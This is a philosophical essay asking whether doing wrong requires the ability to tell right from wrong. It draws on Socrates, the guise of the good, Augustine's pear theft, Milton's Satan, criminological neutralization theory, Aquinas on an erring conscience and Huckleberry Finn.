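Socrates added "if there be such a man" because he held that nobody does wrong willingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Plato maintains this view from the *Apology* to the *Laws*. It seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since most people can remember doing something they knew they should not do.

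Socrates answers this in the *Protagoras*, in an argument that Hannan sets out in detail. People say that they sometimes do what they know is bad because pleasure overcomes them. When Socrates asks why they call those things bad, they say that too much food and drink leads to illness and poverty, which are painful, and that surgery is good because it leads to pleasure later. So pleasure is their only standard of what is good. Their claim then becomes that they knowingly chose something bad because the good overcame them, which Socrates finds absurd. He thinks they made a mistake in measurement, because a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is.

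The argument seems to depend on treating pleasure as the good, and many scholars doubt that Socrates believed this himself. It is also about what is good for the person choosing. A thief may know that stealing is wrong and correctly expect to enjoy the money. To show that she is also mistaken, Socrates needs his further belief that people who do wrong damage their own souls. Anyone who doubts this can accept his account of overeating and still think that people steal knowing it is wrong.

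It could be true both that voluntary wrongdoers are good people and that there are no voluntary wrongdoers, although these two Socratic theses look incompatible. If nobody in a village owns a horse, it is true, although not very informative, that no horse owner in the village is poor. Similarly, Socrates can say that anyone who did wrong voluntarily would be good without calling any actual wrongdoer good.

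Scholars disagree about what Plato wanted readers to make of this. Hannan says that most take the phrase "if there be such a man" as a hint that Socrates is not serious, and many read the argument as showing that Hippias's assumptions lead to absurdity. She contrasts them with Jones and Sharma, who argued in 2017 that Socrates means what he says. In their view, an expert in justice would see that injustice could never benefit her, so she would never use her power to commit it.

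Hannan herself thinks that Socrates has not yet decided that nobody does wrong willingly. He finds his own examples convincing, but he also sees Hippias's point that we forgive involuntary wrongs more easily. The thesis that nobody does injustice willingly would let him keep both. Hannan cites the *Apology*, where Socrates says that people who do wrong involuntarily need private instruction, not a trial. This suggests that courts should try voluntary wrongdoers, which would be odd if he believed there were none. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the same passage to show that Socrates thought the proper response to wrongdoing was education, and the passage could be read either way.

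Hannan also notices that Socrates calls justice *epistēmē*, or knowledge, but speaks of *technē*, or craft, when describing voluntary injustice. She takes this as a sign that Plato was looking for a stronger kind of knowledge, which nobody who had it would misuse. Weiss thinks the change of word does not change the meaning. One word is weak evidence, but Hannan's main idea does not depend on it. If moral knowledge guarantees good conduct, it must differ from medicine, which a poisoner can use as well as a doctor.

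If Socrates did reconcile the two theses in this way, wrongdoing would be evidence of ignorance, because nobody with moral knowledge would do wrong. Hannan imagines two diners who leave a restaurant without paying. One believes he has paid and the other knows he has not. On the Socratic view, both act from ignorance, but the second is ignorant of what justice requires. That is a more serious kind of ignorance and might explain why we punish him more severely.

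The second diner may still be able to tell right from wrong in the ordinary sense. He might agree that people should pay for their meals, and be indignant if a customer cheated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Socrates sets a very high standard for knowledge, at least as high as that for professional expertise. Discernment requires much less. So even if Socrates is right that nobody with moral knowledge does wrong, plenty of people with discernment may still do wrong.

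### What a reliable wrongdoer has to know

Plato shows that a person needs to know a subject to go right or wrong in it at will. It is harder to say which subject a wrongdoer's skill belongs to. When Hippias lies about three times seven hundred, he is aiming at a false answer, so he needs to know the true one. But most wrongdoers are aiming at something other than wrongness.

An embezzler who steals from the same firm for ten years without anyone noticing does wrong every time, and he does not succeed by luck. He must know a lot about bookkeeping and about what the auditors check. But he chooses his thefts because they are profitable and hard to detect, and someone with the same training and no idea that stealing is wrong could choose exactly the same ones. Aristotle says in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a clever bad man can reason correctly about how to get what he wants and end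 up with a great evil. The embezzler's success shows that he is good at reasoning about means, but not that he knows which ends are worth having.

Cruelty comes closer to requiring moral knowledge, because a torturer has to know what hurts people, and the pain is a large part of what makes torture wrong. But JoJo, the dictator's son, knows what hurts his subjects and still cannot see that he should not hurt them.

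To extend Plato's argument from skills to morality, we would have to show that the wrongdoer needed to tell right from wrong in order to do what he did. That is hard to show for the embezzler but much easier for the vandal, who smashes the memorial because doing so is wrong.

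## Wrongs that depend on seeing them as wrong

Three houseguests each open a drawer and read their host's diary. Anna grew up in a family who read one another's diaries aloud, and it doesn't occur to her that reading this one is wrong. Ben knows he should leave the diary alone, but he wants to find out what his host thinks of him. Clara reads it because doing so is wrong. She has no interest in the host, and she would not have read the diary if he had invited everyone to look.

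All three read the diary on purpose, so if reading it is wrong, all three are deliberate wrongdoers. Ben, like the thief, knows the act is wrong, so he must have classified it as wrong. It seems that Clara, who resembles the vandal, must have done so too. But Anna may have had no moral thought about it, and if there are people like her, the deliberate claim is false.

A defender of the claim could answer that Anna did judge her act, because everyone sees some good in whatever they do on purpose.

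### The guise of the good

Philosophers call this view "the guise of the good". In its usual form, it is the view that people think everything they desire or pursue is good in some way (Tenenbaum 2013, *Guise of the Good*). It goes back at least to Plato, who held the closely related view that no one does wrong willingly.

The best-known modern defence is by Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957). When somebody acts on purpose, we can ask him why, and Anscombe thought that his answers must eventually show what is desirable about the act. Tenenbaum's handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, gives the example of a man pumping water. If he says he wants the water to flow a mile further south, we still want to know why, but if he says that the children there have no clean water, we don't need to ask anything else. By contrast, Anscombe finds it unintelligible that a man would spread all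 his green books on the roof for no particular reason, or that another would want a saucer of mud but not want it for anything. An opponent can reply that people could want these things, even though they are strange things to want.

Defenders of the view also compare action with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining takes that to be true, even if the sky is clear. Similarly, they say, someone who acts on purpose takes the act to be good, even if it is terrible.

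If they are right, Anna saw some good in reading the diary, perhaps that it would be fun. But seeing the fun in something isn't a moral categorisation, so this doesn't support the deliberate claim. Tenenbaum says the thesis concerns what people think good in general, not what they think morally good. A person who never acts on a moral judgement is therefore no counterexample to it. The thesis also leaves open whether someone who judges an act to be wrong must be at least slightly motivated to avoid it.

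In Genesis, Eve judges that the forbidden fruit is "good for food" and will make her wise, and then eats it. But knowledge of good and evil comes from eating the fruit. In *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, Schmid mentions a puzzle that readers have found here. If Eve could not yet judge what was good, she seems not to be guilty, and if she could, it is hard to see what she had to gain. Part of the puzzle disappears if "good" has both a moral and a non-moral sense. A hungry toddler can tell that a pear is good to eat without knowing anything about moral goodness.

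Some versions of the thesis do not require the agent to believe that her act is good. Tenenbaum distinguishes a "content" version, on which she does believe this, from an "attitude" version, on which wanting or intending something is itself a way of taking it to be good. He discusses the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he sees no value in doing so. On the attitude version, the act still looks good to him, just as one of two equal lines can still look longer after we have measured them.

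Tenenbaum thinks the attitude version better accounts for people who act against their own beliefs about what is good. It also more easily explains how animals and small children can want things. But on this version, the toddler who bites takes biting to be good only in the way a dog takes a bone to be good, which is not a moral categorisation. So the attitude version is easier to defend but gives the deliberate claim even less support.

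Even a thought containing the word "should" need not be moral. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell, 2018) describes a man called Dave who was walking down a quiet street one night when it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of an approaching car. It seemed to make perfect sense, so he did it. The car stopped just in time. When the driver demanded an explanation, Dave had no idea why he had done it.

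### Augustine's pears

Clara raises the opposite problem. She clearly seems to have made a moral judgement, but it is hard to see what good she found in the act.

The most famous real example of this kind is in Book 2 of Augustine's *Confessions*. One night in his sixteenth year, Augustine and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. The pears didn't look or taste good, and his parents had better ones. The boys barely tried them before throwing them to the pigs. Augustine says that they knew stealing was wrong and that only the evil itself tempted him.

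Augustine finds this hard to believe, even of himself. A murderer, he says, wants his victim's wife or property, fears losing something, or wants revenge. Nobody would believe that a man had murdered simply for the sake of murdering. So Augustine looks for a motive, and Schmid finds two in the text. One is defiance, since by breaking God's law and getting away with it Augustine could imagine he was as free as God. The other is company, since he is certain he would never have done it alone, and says that among his friends he was ashamed of not being shameless.

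Thomas Aquinas concluded that Augustine stole to behave like his friends, try something new, or break a rule, and did not really love evil for its own sake. Most later scholars have agreed. Schmid is less satisfied, because a boy determined to obey nobody should not care so much what a gang thinks of him. He suggests separating each boy's reason for joining in from the point of what they did together. Each boy wanted some excitement with his friends, which is ordinary, but the group may still have done something that none of them saw any point in.

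The two motives require different kinds of moral knowledge. Augustine could defy God's law only if he thought it forbade the theft, but he only had to know what other people found shameful to be ashamed of not being shameless. A boy who joined in only because he didn't want to go home yet may not have thought about God's law or what others found shameful.

We should also be careful about relying on Augustine's memory. He began the *Confessions* more than twenty-five years after the theft, when he was a bishop with a theory of sin, and he ends the story by calling it a tangled knot that he hates to think about.

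### Milton's Satan

Philosophers who want a clearer example than Augustine often turn to Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667). After losing a war against God, Satan says, "Evil be thou my Good."

Anscombe thought that even Satan acts for an apparent good. If we asked him what was good about evil, he might condemn the good as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious" and say that choosing evil kept his will free. He would then be acting for the sake of liberty, which is an understandable thing to value.

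In 1992, the philosopher David Velleman objected that this makes Satan "just another well-intended fool". Velleman thinks a truly satanic agent wants things he correctly believes are unworthy of approval. In *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, Fremstedal (2019) replies that Satan could be choosing a lesser good over a greater one, which differs from meaning well and getting the facts wrong. For example, a general who sacrifices an army for his own glory may know exactly how many men will die.

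Tenenbaum points out that Satan does not seem to like disgusting food or badly played music. If badness as such attracted him, he should find these at least a little appealing. This is a good reason to think that Satan wants something more specific, such as rebellion. It also strengthens the case for moral categorisation, because someone drawn to treachery but not to bad music must be able to tell moral badness from other kinds.

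*Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) offers another explanation, that Satan loves success in action. But if he sets out to do evil and enjoys succeeding, he still needs some idea of what evil is.

Satan's earlier rebellion is less clear. It begins when God places his Son above all the angels and demands that they accept the Son's authority. On Mulgan's (2026) interpretation in *Why philosophers should read Paradise Lost*, no perfect rational creature would willingly disobey a command it believed to be legitimate, so Satan must first have doubted God's authority to give it. If so, the most famous character to choose evil for its own sake began more like the persecutor than the vandal, by doing something he did not believe was wrong.

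### Despair and spite

Other objections to the guise of the good involve people rather than devils. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker complained that philosophers assumed only the good attracts us. He thought this ignored much of ordinary life. Someone in a state of accidie, or spiritual apathy, may see all the good she could do but lack the will or strength to do any of it. Velleman describes a man so bitterly disappointed that every attempt to improve things seems absurd to him, and he resolves never to do anything worthwhile again. Critics also point to spite, which is more common. As Kirwin (2023) puts their case in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, a person can make a malicious comment to hurt someone while knowing that it won't make anything better.

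Defenders have answers to these cases. Tenenbaum suggests that an apathetic person still values things but thinks the conditions for achieving them are missing. Fremstedal notes that Velleman's man could not have been so disappointed unless he had lost something he thought was good. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend a modest version of the thesis, on which people do what seems good to them or, failing that, the least bad thing available. Spite is harder to explain this way, because the speaker could have said nothing. Perhaps she expects to enjoy the other person's discomfort, but someone can make such a remark without enjoying anything about it.

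These examples don't count against the deliberate claim, whoever is right about the guise of the good. Velleman's man cannot resolve to avoid everything worthwhile without some idea of what is worthwhile, and the apathetic person sees the good she fails to do. The spiteful speaker is a more doubtful case, because knowing that a remark won't improve anything is different from judging it to be wrong.

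### Two ways of acting for the bad

A boy torments a cat because he likes to see it suffer. The cat's suffering makes this wrong, so in a sense he does it because of what is wrong with it. But he may never have asked himself whether it is wrong. When we say Clara reads the diary "because it is wrong", we mean that the wrongness itself is her reason.

In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) draws a similar distinction between two versions of acting for the bad. In what he calls the motive version, the features that make an act bad can motivate an agent to do it. The agent has no false beliefs about those features, such as that they are good, but need not know or believe that they are bad. In the normative version, the agent believes that the act is bad and treats its badness as a reason for doing it.

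Raz thinks people do act for the bad in the motive sense. Motives can influence us without our noticing, and can even contribute to an accident, such as knocking over a wine glass. He also thinks people are bad if bad motives lie behind their significant actions, whether or not they believe those motives are bad. If he is right, we can call the boy who torments the cat cruel without supposing that the boy has made any moral judgement.

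The normative version is harder to understand, because the badness of an act is not a reason to do it. Raz suggests that people who claim to have done something because it was bad usually have a more ordinary reason. They may enjoy harming a particular person, or want to shock those who think the act is bad.

A person who wants to shock others only has to know what they disapprove of. A teenager might burn a flag to outrage his uncle without having any opinion of his own about flags. Clara and the vandal may likewise have noticed only that other people call their acts wrong, though it is easy to assume from what they say that they have judged the acts wrong themselves. An anthropologist could notice which acts a society calls wrong even if she thought its morality was nonsense.

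Raz allows one possible exception, whom he calls the Luciferian. This person understands that badness cannot be a reason but tries to make it one anyway, just as someone might want to add one to one and not get two. He may really act on the irrational belief that he has succeeded, or the belief may only hide his true motive from him. In both cases he has to regard the act as bad, so the deliberate claim is true of him. But he also needs views about what can count as a reason, and we can't expect most vandals to have them.

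### What a wrongdoer must know about the good

Oderberg's *All for the Good* (2015) gives an argument that would also apply to Anna. He thinks that evil is the absence of good, as sickness is the absence of healthy functioning. An agent can therefore cause an evil only by removing something good, and Oderberg argues that she must in some way recognise that good. He thinks only someone insane or deluded could fail to recognise it.

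This seems too strong. Anna is sane, but she has never thought of a diary as private, so she doesn't realise that she is taking anything from her host. A man who cuts down a tree for firewood may not think about the birds that nest in it.

Oderberg's argument is more convincing about murder. A woman who poisons her uncle for his money knows that she is depriving him of his life, and probably knows that he values it. But she could know this and think that killing him was wrong, think that he deserved it, or not consider the morality of it at all. Oderberg himself describes a cruel dictator who believes that exterminating millions of his subjects is right. Like the persecutor, the dictator makes a moral categorisation but gets it wrong.

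Kant gives the deliberate claim more support. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he denies that human beings can have a diabolical will, a will motivated by opposition to the moral law. He thinks that even the worst person does not reject the law altogether, because anyone who can reason can't help recognizing its authority. An evil person puts self-love first and obeys the law only when it suits him. Ben is a typical wrongdoer on this view, and Clara must have some other motive that she hasn't admitted, such as pride in her own daring.

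If Kant is right, every rational human wrongdoer has some awareness of morality. But someone can be aware of the moral law in general without applying it to a particular act. Anna might have a strong sense of duty about promises and debts that she has never connected with diaries. Kant's view also covers only people who are rational in his sense, and we can't tell from a wrong act whether the person who did it is one of them.

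### Humiliation and dehumanisation

Even if Anna is possible, most real wrongdoers may be more like Ben. One reason to think so is that some common forms of cruelty seem to make sense only if the cruel person recognises something important about the victim.

In March 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, crowds in Vienna forced Jews to scrub the pavements while onlookers jeered. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats, but nobody would try to humiliate a rat, because to humiliate someone you have to think that he cares how other people regard him.

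In *Down Girl* (2018), the philosopher Kate Manne uses considerations like this against the popular idea that people commit atrocities because they fail to see their victims as human. She argues that seeing someone as human can itself provoke hostility, since only a person can be a rival, a traitor or an upstart. One of her main examples is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He had complained at length that women denied him affection, which would be an odd complaint if he did not think they had feelings and preferences.

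David Livingstone Smith defends the idea that Manne criticises. In *Less Than Human* (2011), he argues that people who dehumanise others think of them as looking human but having the essence of a lesser creature. This would explain how ordinary people overcome their reluctance to kill, but it does not easily explain why they also humiliate their victims. Smith later revised his account to deal with this problem. *Paradoxes of Dehumanization* (2016) argues that dehumanisers see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous and threatening.

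Manne's argument works well against the simple view that persecutors see their victims only as animals. It works less well against Smith's later view, because a crowd that saw its victims as partly human could still want to humiliate them. Within the same mob, some people may believe the propaganda, while others may enjoy bringing down a neighbour they have always envied.

Manne and Smith disagree about how persecutors see their victims, which is a different question from how persecutors judge what they do to them. A Victorian schoolmaster who made a boy stand in the corner in a dunce's cap knew that the boy was a person and that he would feel ashamed, which was the purpose of the cap. He may also have believed that it would do the boy good. Many people who are sure that dogs are not persons still think it is wrong to torment them. So recognising that an act is wrong neither requires seeing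 the victim as a person nor follows from it.

A person who humiliates someone understands shame and status, which an 18-month-old probably doesn't. If he thinks his victim is a traitor who deserves it, he is also making a moral judgement. The persecutor might likewise think that heretics deserve what he does to them.

### What offenders' excuses show

Excuses may be better evidence that a wrongdoer recognises his act as wrong. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young delinquents who really believed stealing was right would have no reason to feel guilty and nothing to excuse. They were replying to some criminologists of the time, who thought delinquents belonged to a subculture that reversed conventional values, so that stealing was right because respectable people said it was wrong.

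Sykes and Matza thought that delinquents behave quite differently. Many seem to feel guilt or shame, and many admire people who are honest and law-abiding. They are also selective about their victims. A boy may steal from strangers but refuse to steal from his friends, or vandalise churches but not those of his own faith. Sykes and Matza inferred that most delinquents accept the ordinary rules but have ways of making exceptions for themselves. They called these "techniques of neutralization" and described five. In the table below, the examples and the last column are an interpretation of what each technique involves.

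| Technique | What an offender might say | What he seems to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I couldn't help it." | The act was wrong, but he is not to blame |
| Denial of injury | "Nobody got hurt." | Hurting people is wrong |
| Denial of the victim | "He had it coming." | Hurting people who do not deserve it is wrong |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The police are worse than we are." | There are standards that the police fail to meet |
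| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I couldn't let my friends down." | Loyalty is a duty, and breaking the law needs a reason |

An offender's sincere excuse is good evidence that he has moral standards, but not always that he thinks he did wrong. A boy who says he couldn't help it may agree that somebody did wrong, while one who says his victim had it coming thinks the beating was deserved. Sykes and Matza saw these excuses as extensions of defences that the law recognises, such as self-defence, and someone who successfully pleads self-defence is not confessing that he did wrong.

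The excuses may not be sincere, however. A boy who has just met a policeman has good reason to say whatever the policeman will accept. He has to know which excuses adults find convincing, but he need not agree with them, just as a child who hides a broken vase may know only that her parents will be angry. He may also spare his friends for practical reasons, since they know where he lives and he will have to face them the next day.

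Sykes and Matza recognised that people often invent excuses after an offence, but their main claim was that excuses also come before it and make it possible, by weakening the hold of a rule that would otherwise have stopped the offender. Raz describes something similar in individual psychology. A man who wants revenge for an accidental injury may persuade himself that it was deliberate, which hides his real motive from him and lets him feel entitled to retaliate.

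To find out which comes first, researchers have to ask people about their attitudes both before and after they offend. In *The Techniques of Neutralization and Violence* (1994), Robert Agnew did this with data from the National Youth Survey, which interviewed the same American adolescents repeatedly. Few of them approved of violence in general, but many accepted justifications for it in particular situations. Those who accepted the justifications tended to be more violent later. The link was strongest among adolescents who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. Sykes and Matza's theory predicts this, because someone who sees nothing wrong with violence doesn't need an excuse for it.

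Agnew's results show that the excuses are not all invented after the fact, but not that they come before a person's first offence. Travis Hirschi suggested in *Causes of Delinquency* (1969) that a boy might make up an excuse after one offence and then rely on it when he commits the next. Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes (2005) reviewed five decades of research and concluded that the theory was better at explaining why people continue to offend than why they start. Hirschi's suggestion fits that conclusion well. If he was right, a first offence could happen without any excuse, and perhaps without much moral thought.

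Not everyone who makes excuses accepts conventional morality either. In *When Being Good Is Bad* (2005), Volkan Topalli reports on interviews with active street criminals in St. Louis. Many felt no need to justify robbery or violence, but they did feel a need to explain why they had sometimes let an insult pass or shown someone mercy, because their code required them to retaliate. These men were classifying acts as right or wrong, or doing something very like it, and they used the same kinds of excuses as other offenders to explain behaviour that conventional morality would call good.

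## Accidental wrongdoing and mistaken moral judgement

Topalli's street criminals meant to do what they did, and so did the three houseguests. The universal claim also covers people who do wrong without meaning to, such as a man who carelessly sits on a stranger's glasses. He doesn't seem to have sorted anything into right and wrong. Still, there is a short argument that he must have:

1. To misclassify an act is still to classify it.
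2. Someone who does wrong by accident misclassifies the act, because he treats something wrong as though it were all right.
3. So accidental wrongdoing involves a moral categorisation.

Misclassifying is a way of classifying. A postal worker who puts a letter for Leeds in the pigeonhole for Leicester has sorted it, though badly. If the letter slides off her desk unnoticed, it also won't reach Leeds, but she hasn't sorted it at all. The argument works only if every accidental wrong involves a mistaken judgement, as the misfiled letter does.

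A person can treat something wrong as though it were all right without judging that it is all right. Similarly, a man who sleeps through a burglary treats the burglar as though he were harmless, but has formed no opinion of him. The phrase "treats something wrong as though it were all right" makes it easy to believe that accidental wrongdoing involves a mistaken moral judgement, because the phrase fits anyone who acts without hesitating.

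### Four kinds of accident

A nurse means to set a pump to deliver 5 millilitres of a drug an hour, but she presses the 5 key twice and sets it to 55. She knows the right dose and would be horrified to give eleven times as much. She may well have judged, correctly, that she ought to give 5, but she made no judgement about giving 55 because she didn't know she was doing it.

People can do wrong through inattention. A driver who glances at his phone fails to notice the cyclist rather than misjudging him. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* gives a milder example. Jeanne wants to let off steam after a long day, so she says whatever comes into her head, which is obviously hurtful to Joseph. Arpaly blames her because the risk of hurting him should have moved her and didn't. Jeanne may not have thought about hurting him, so she need not have decided that it was acceptable.

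An agent can do wrong through ignorance of fact. In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines a man who takes a dislike to his donkey and goes to shoot it. He aims carefully, fires, and finds that he has killed his neighbour's donkey instead. His mistake was about which donkey he was shooting. He may have believed that he was free to shoot his own, and the mix-up doesn't show that he was wrong about that.

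A defender of the argument could say that the shooter also misclassified the act, since he thought he was allowed to shoot the animal in front of him. This is fair if he considered whether he was allowed to. But people don't usually ask themselves whether they may take their own coats from a rack, and someone who takes a stranger's identical coat by mistake probably hasn't asked either.

The persecutor has a mistaken conscience. He knows whom he is arresting and why, and he has considered what he ought to do about heretics, but he has reached the wrong answer. The argument works in this case because he does wrong unintentionally by acting on a false moral judgement, which nobody could do without having made a moral judgement.

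Accidental wrongdoing and mistaken moral judgement can occur together. Suppose a persecutor believes it is right to arrest heretics, and he arrests a faithful Catholic because his clerk miscopied a name. He is acting on a false moral belief and a false belief about who is a heretic. Only the moral belief shows that he has sorted acts into right and wrong.

### The ability a careless person doesn't use

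A defender can reply that careless people could have done better. We blame a careless driver but excuse one who has an unexpected seizure, and the obvious difference is that the careless driver could have seen the danger and understood why it mattered. So perhaps even careless wrongdoing involves the ability to tell right from wrong.

The driver does have the ability to tell right from wrong but is not using it, just as a sleeping librarian can catalogue books but is not cataloguing any. The reply therefore replaces the universal claim with the capacity claim.

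The accident gives little support to the capacity claim either. We believe the driver can tell right from wrong because he is an ordinary adult, and we would believe it even if he had never hit anyone. A nine-year-old who had taken his father's car, or a man with no moral sense who was also looking at his phone, could have hit the cyclist in the same way.

The driver may have weighed the risk of picking up his phone and decided to take it, and the defender can count that as a judgement. But the driver may instead have acted out of habit, as many people do, and may never have decided to form the habit. Aquinas holds that ignorance is indirectly voluntary when someone negligently fails to want to know what he has a duty to know (*Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6). This may be a good reason to blame the driver, but it describes a desire he lacked, not a judgement he made.

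Arpaly can also explain the blame without supposing a hidden judgement. She points out that people who care little about something tend to notice it less. When a husband leaves dust on the floor, it is hard to say whether he doesn't see it or doesn't mind it, and often both are partly true. Similarly, the driver's failure to look may show that he cares too little about other people's safety, even if he has never asked himself how much he should care.

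### Aquinas on a conscience that errs

A mistaken conscience needs a closer look, since it is the one kind of accident that always involves moral categorisation. In *Question Seventeen* of his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas describes conscience as the act of applying knowledge to a particular deed. He compares it to a syllogism, such as this one:

1. I must not do anything that God's law forbids.
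2. God's law forbids me to sleep with this woman.
3. So I must not sleep with her.

Aquinas thinks that we know the general principle through *synderesis*, a natural grasp of the most basic moral truths, and that synderesis never errs. We make mistakes when we apply the principle. We may have false beliefs about what God forbids. Aquinas thought this was true of heretics who refused to swear oaths. We may also be wrong about what is just in civil life, or reason badly from true premises.

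A defender of the capacity claim might welcome synderesis, because it would mean that even the persecutor knows that he should not do evil. But this knowledge is very limited. Someone who can't distinguish red from green may still know that drivers must stop at a red light. Similarly, the persecutor has no doubt that he should avoid evil, but he can't tell which acts are evil, at least where heretics are concerned.

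In the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether it is wrong to act against a mistaken conscience. Some theologians thought it wrong only when the act itself was neither good nor bad, such as picking up a leaf. Aquinas thinks it is always wrong, because we choose an act as our reason presents it to us. If a man thinks it is evil to believe in Christ but believes anyway, he is choosing what he takes to be evil. Similarly, if a man ignores a governor's order because he doesn't want to obey it, while believing it came from the emperor, he is defying the emperor as far as he knows.

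A person who obeys a mistaken conscience may still do wrong. Aquinas cites a verse in John's Gospel about people who will kill the apostles and think they are serving God. He says an error excuses a person only if it comes from ignorance of the circumstances, without negligence. So a man has an excuse if he sleeps with another man's wife because he mistakes her for his own, but not if he does it because he believes it is his duty, since he ought to have known God's law.

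The second man then seems to have no way to avoid sin, because he does wrong whether he follows his conscience or defies it. Aquinas replies that the man can give up his mistaken belief. But this is difficult, because a man who is certain that God wants him to burn heretics sees no need to reconsider.

Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, reaches a similarly severe verdict with a different argument. He argues that war criminals who act from ideology are blameworthy even if they believe they are acting rightly, because their conduct shows that they lack an aversion to death and suffering. On this view, we can blame them for what they fail to care about without claiming that they secretly knew better.

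Aristotle sometimes seems to think that all bad people are mistaken about morality. *Practical Ignorance in Moral Actions* (1951) quotes his remark that "every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do." If this were always true, wickedness would be evidence that a person could not tell right from wrong. But the purse thief is a counterexample to Socrates's view that nobody knowingly acts against what is best, and the same article notes that Aristotle himself rejects that view because it conflicts with plain facts.

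### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty. Huck thinks that Jim's owner, Miss Watson, never did him any harm, and that he is helping to steal her property. When Jim says he will get someone to steal his children if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked and decides to turn him in. As Huck sets off for the shore in a canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Huck then meets two men hunting for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that the man is white.

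Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's dilemma over giving Jim up as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning principles that a person sincerely accepts but that Bennett deeply disapproves of. In Bennett's view, Huck's feelings for Jim are no more a moral judgement than a mother's distress when her sick child screams at the doctor is a judgement that the doctor should leave. Bennett notes that Huck has plenty of reasons for giving Jim up and none for protecting him. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck feels sick but doesn't consider what friends owe each other.

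If Bennett is right, Huck does the right thing while thinking it is wrong, which is the opposite of the persecutor's mistake. Both have made a moral categorisation, but an incorrect one.

Bennett's real-life example is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler said they had seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and, with some exceptions, had "remained decent fellows." Himmler told his doctor that the killing would be a great burden for him. He also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and that his morality overcame it.

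Holton disputes this in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, finding no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for the people he killed. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler told the generals to be decent to people of their own blood and to nobody else, and called it a crime against that blood to worry about others. He was also discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before the murders, and blamed them on the strain of being good and decent all the time.

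Holton's evidence is strong, but it hardly bears on whether Himmler made moral judgements. Someone who thinks that sympathy for Jews is a crime against his own people is classifying conduct as right or wrong, though he is doing it monstrously badly. In *The Nazi Conscience*, Koonz similarly writes of a "Nazi morality" based on the belief that not everyone with a human face is human.

It is harder to know how far Himmler believed what he said. In a speech to party officials, reprinted as *Moral Dilemmas* (1995), he called the "Jewish question" the most difficult issue of his life. He needed his listeners' help and had obvious reasons to present mass murder to them as a painful duty. Like the delinquents' excuses, his speeches are better evidence of what his audience would accept than of what he privately thought.

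Bennett's third example is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God would be right to torment sinners for ever, because a crime against an infinitely good being is infinitely bad. He also thought the saints in heaven would watch and rejoice. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards did not torment the damned himself. But we can learn little about how someone would judge a theft or a broken promise from their belief about what God may do to sinners.

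Bennett's essay also suggests how a person might correct a mistaken conscience, which Aquinas left unclear. Huck assumes that morality is whatever the people of rural Missouri taught him, so when he can't live up to it, he decides to give up morality. It doesn't occur to him to change his principles. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but what he saw there, including a man choking on poison gas, changed his principles and made him almost a pacifist. Sympathy can therefore help people correct their moral judgements, but it can also mislead them. For example, Bennett thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, despite the pity the fighting aroused.

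### Doing right while judging it wrong

On Bennett's reading, Huck is kind but does the right thing more or less by luck. Arpaly, by contrast, thinks people deserve praise for doing right when they act for the reasons that make the act right, whether or not they recognise those reasons as moral. On the raft, Huck sees every day that Jim talks, hopes and worries much as he does. He even apologises to Jim, which would make no sense if he thought of Jim as property. Arpaly suggests that Huck has come to see Jim as a person without ever putting this into words, and that this is why he can't betray him.

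If so, Huck responds to a moral reason while believing that he is doing wrong. Arpaly insists that he does not believe, at any level, that he is doing right. She compares him to a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates.

She also explains why some soft-hearted lapses deserve less credit than others. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, sometimes felt compassion for the regime's victims and regarded it as weakness. Suppose that one evening he was too tired to resist this feeling and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, his concern was so shallow that it could move him only when he was exhausted, whereas Huck's is strong enough to overcome everything he has learned about right and wrong.

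Holton doubts that this is what happens in the novel. Twain revised the episode for public readings in 1895, and in the new version Huck says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." In another version, Huck blames his conscience for making him miserable whatever he does, and tells it that it doesn't know right from wrong. Twain described the story as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". So Twain's Huck seems torn between two moral views, rather than sure that he is doing wrong.

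Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant, which is fair, since an imaginary Huck could still show that such a person is possible. Holton accepts this but thinks such people are rare, for two reasons. People like to think well of themselves, so someone who is acting for a good reason will usually notice it. Sympathy also pushes us towards moral beliefs, much as seeing something pushes us to believe it is there. We can resist the belief, as we do after measuring the lines in an optical illusion, but the lines still look unequal.

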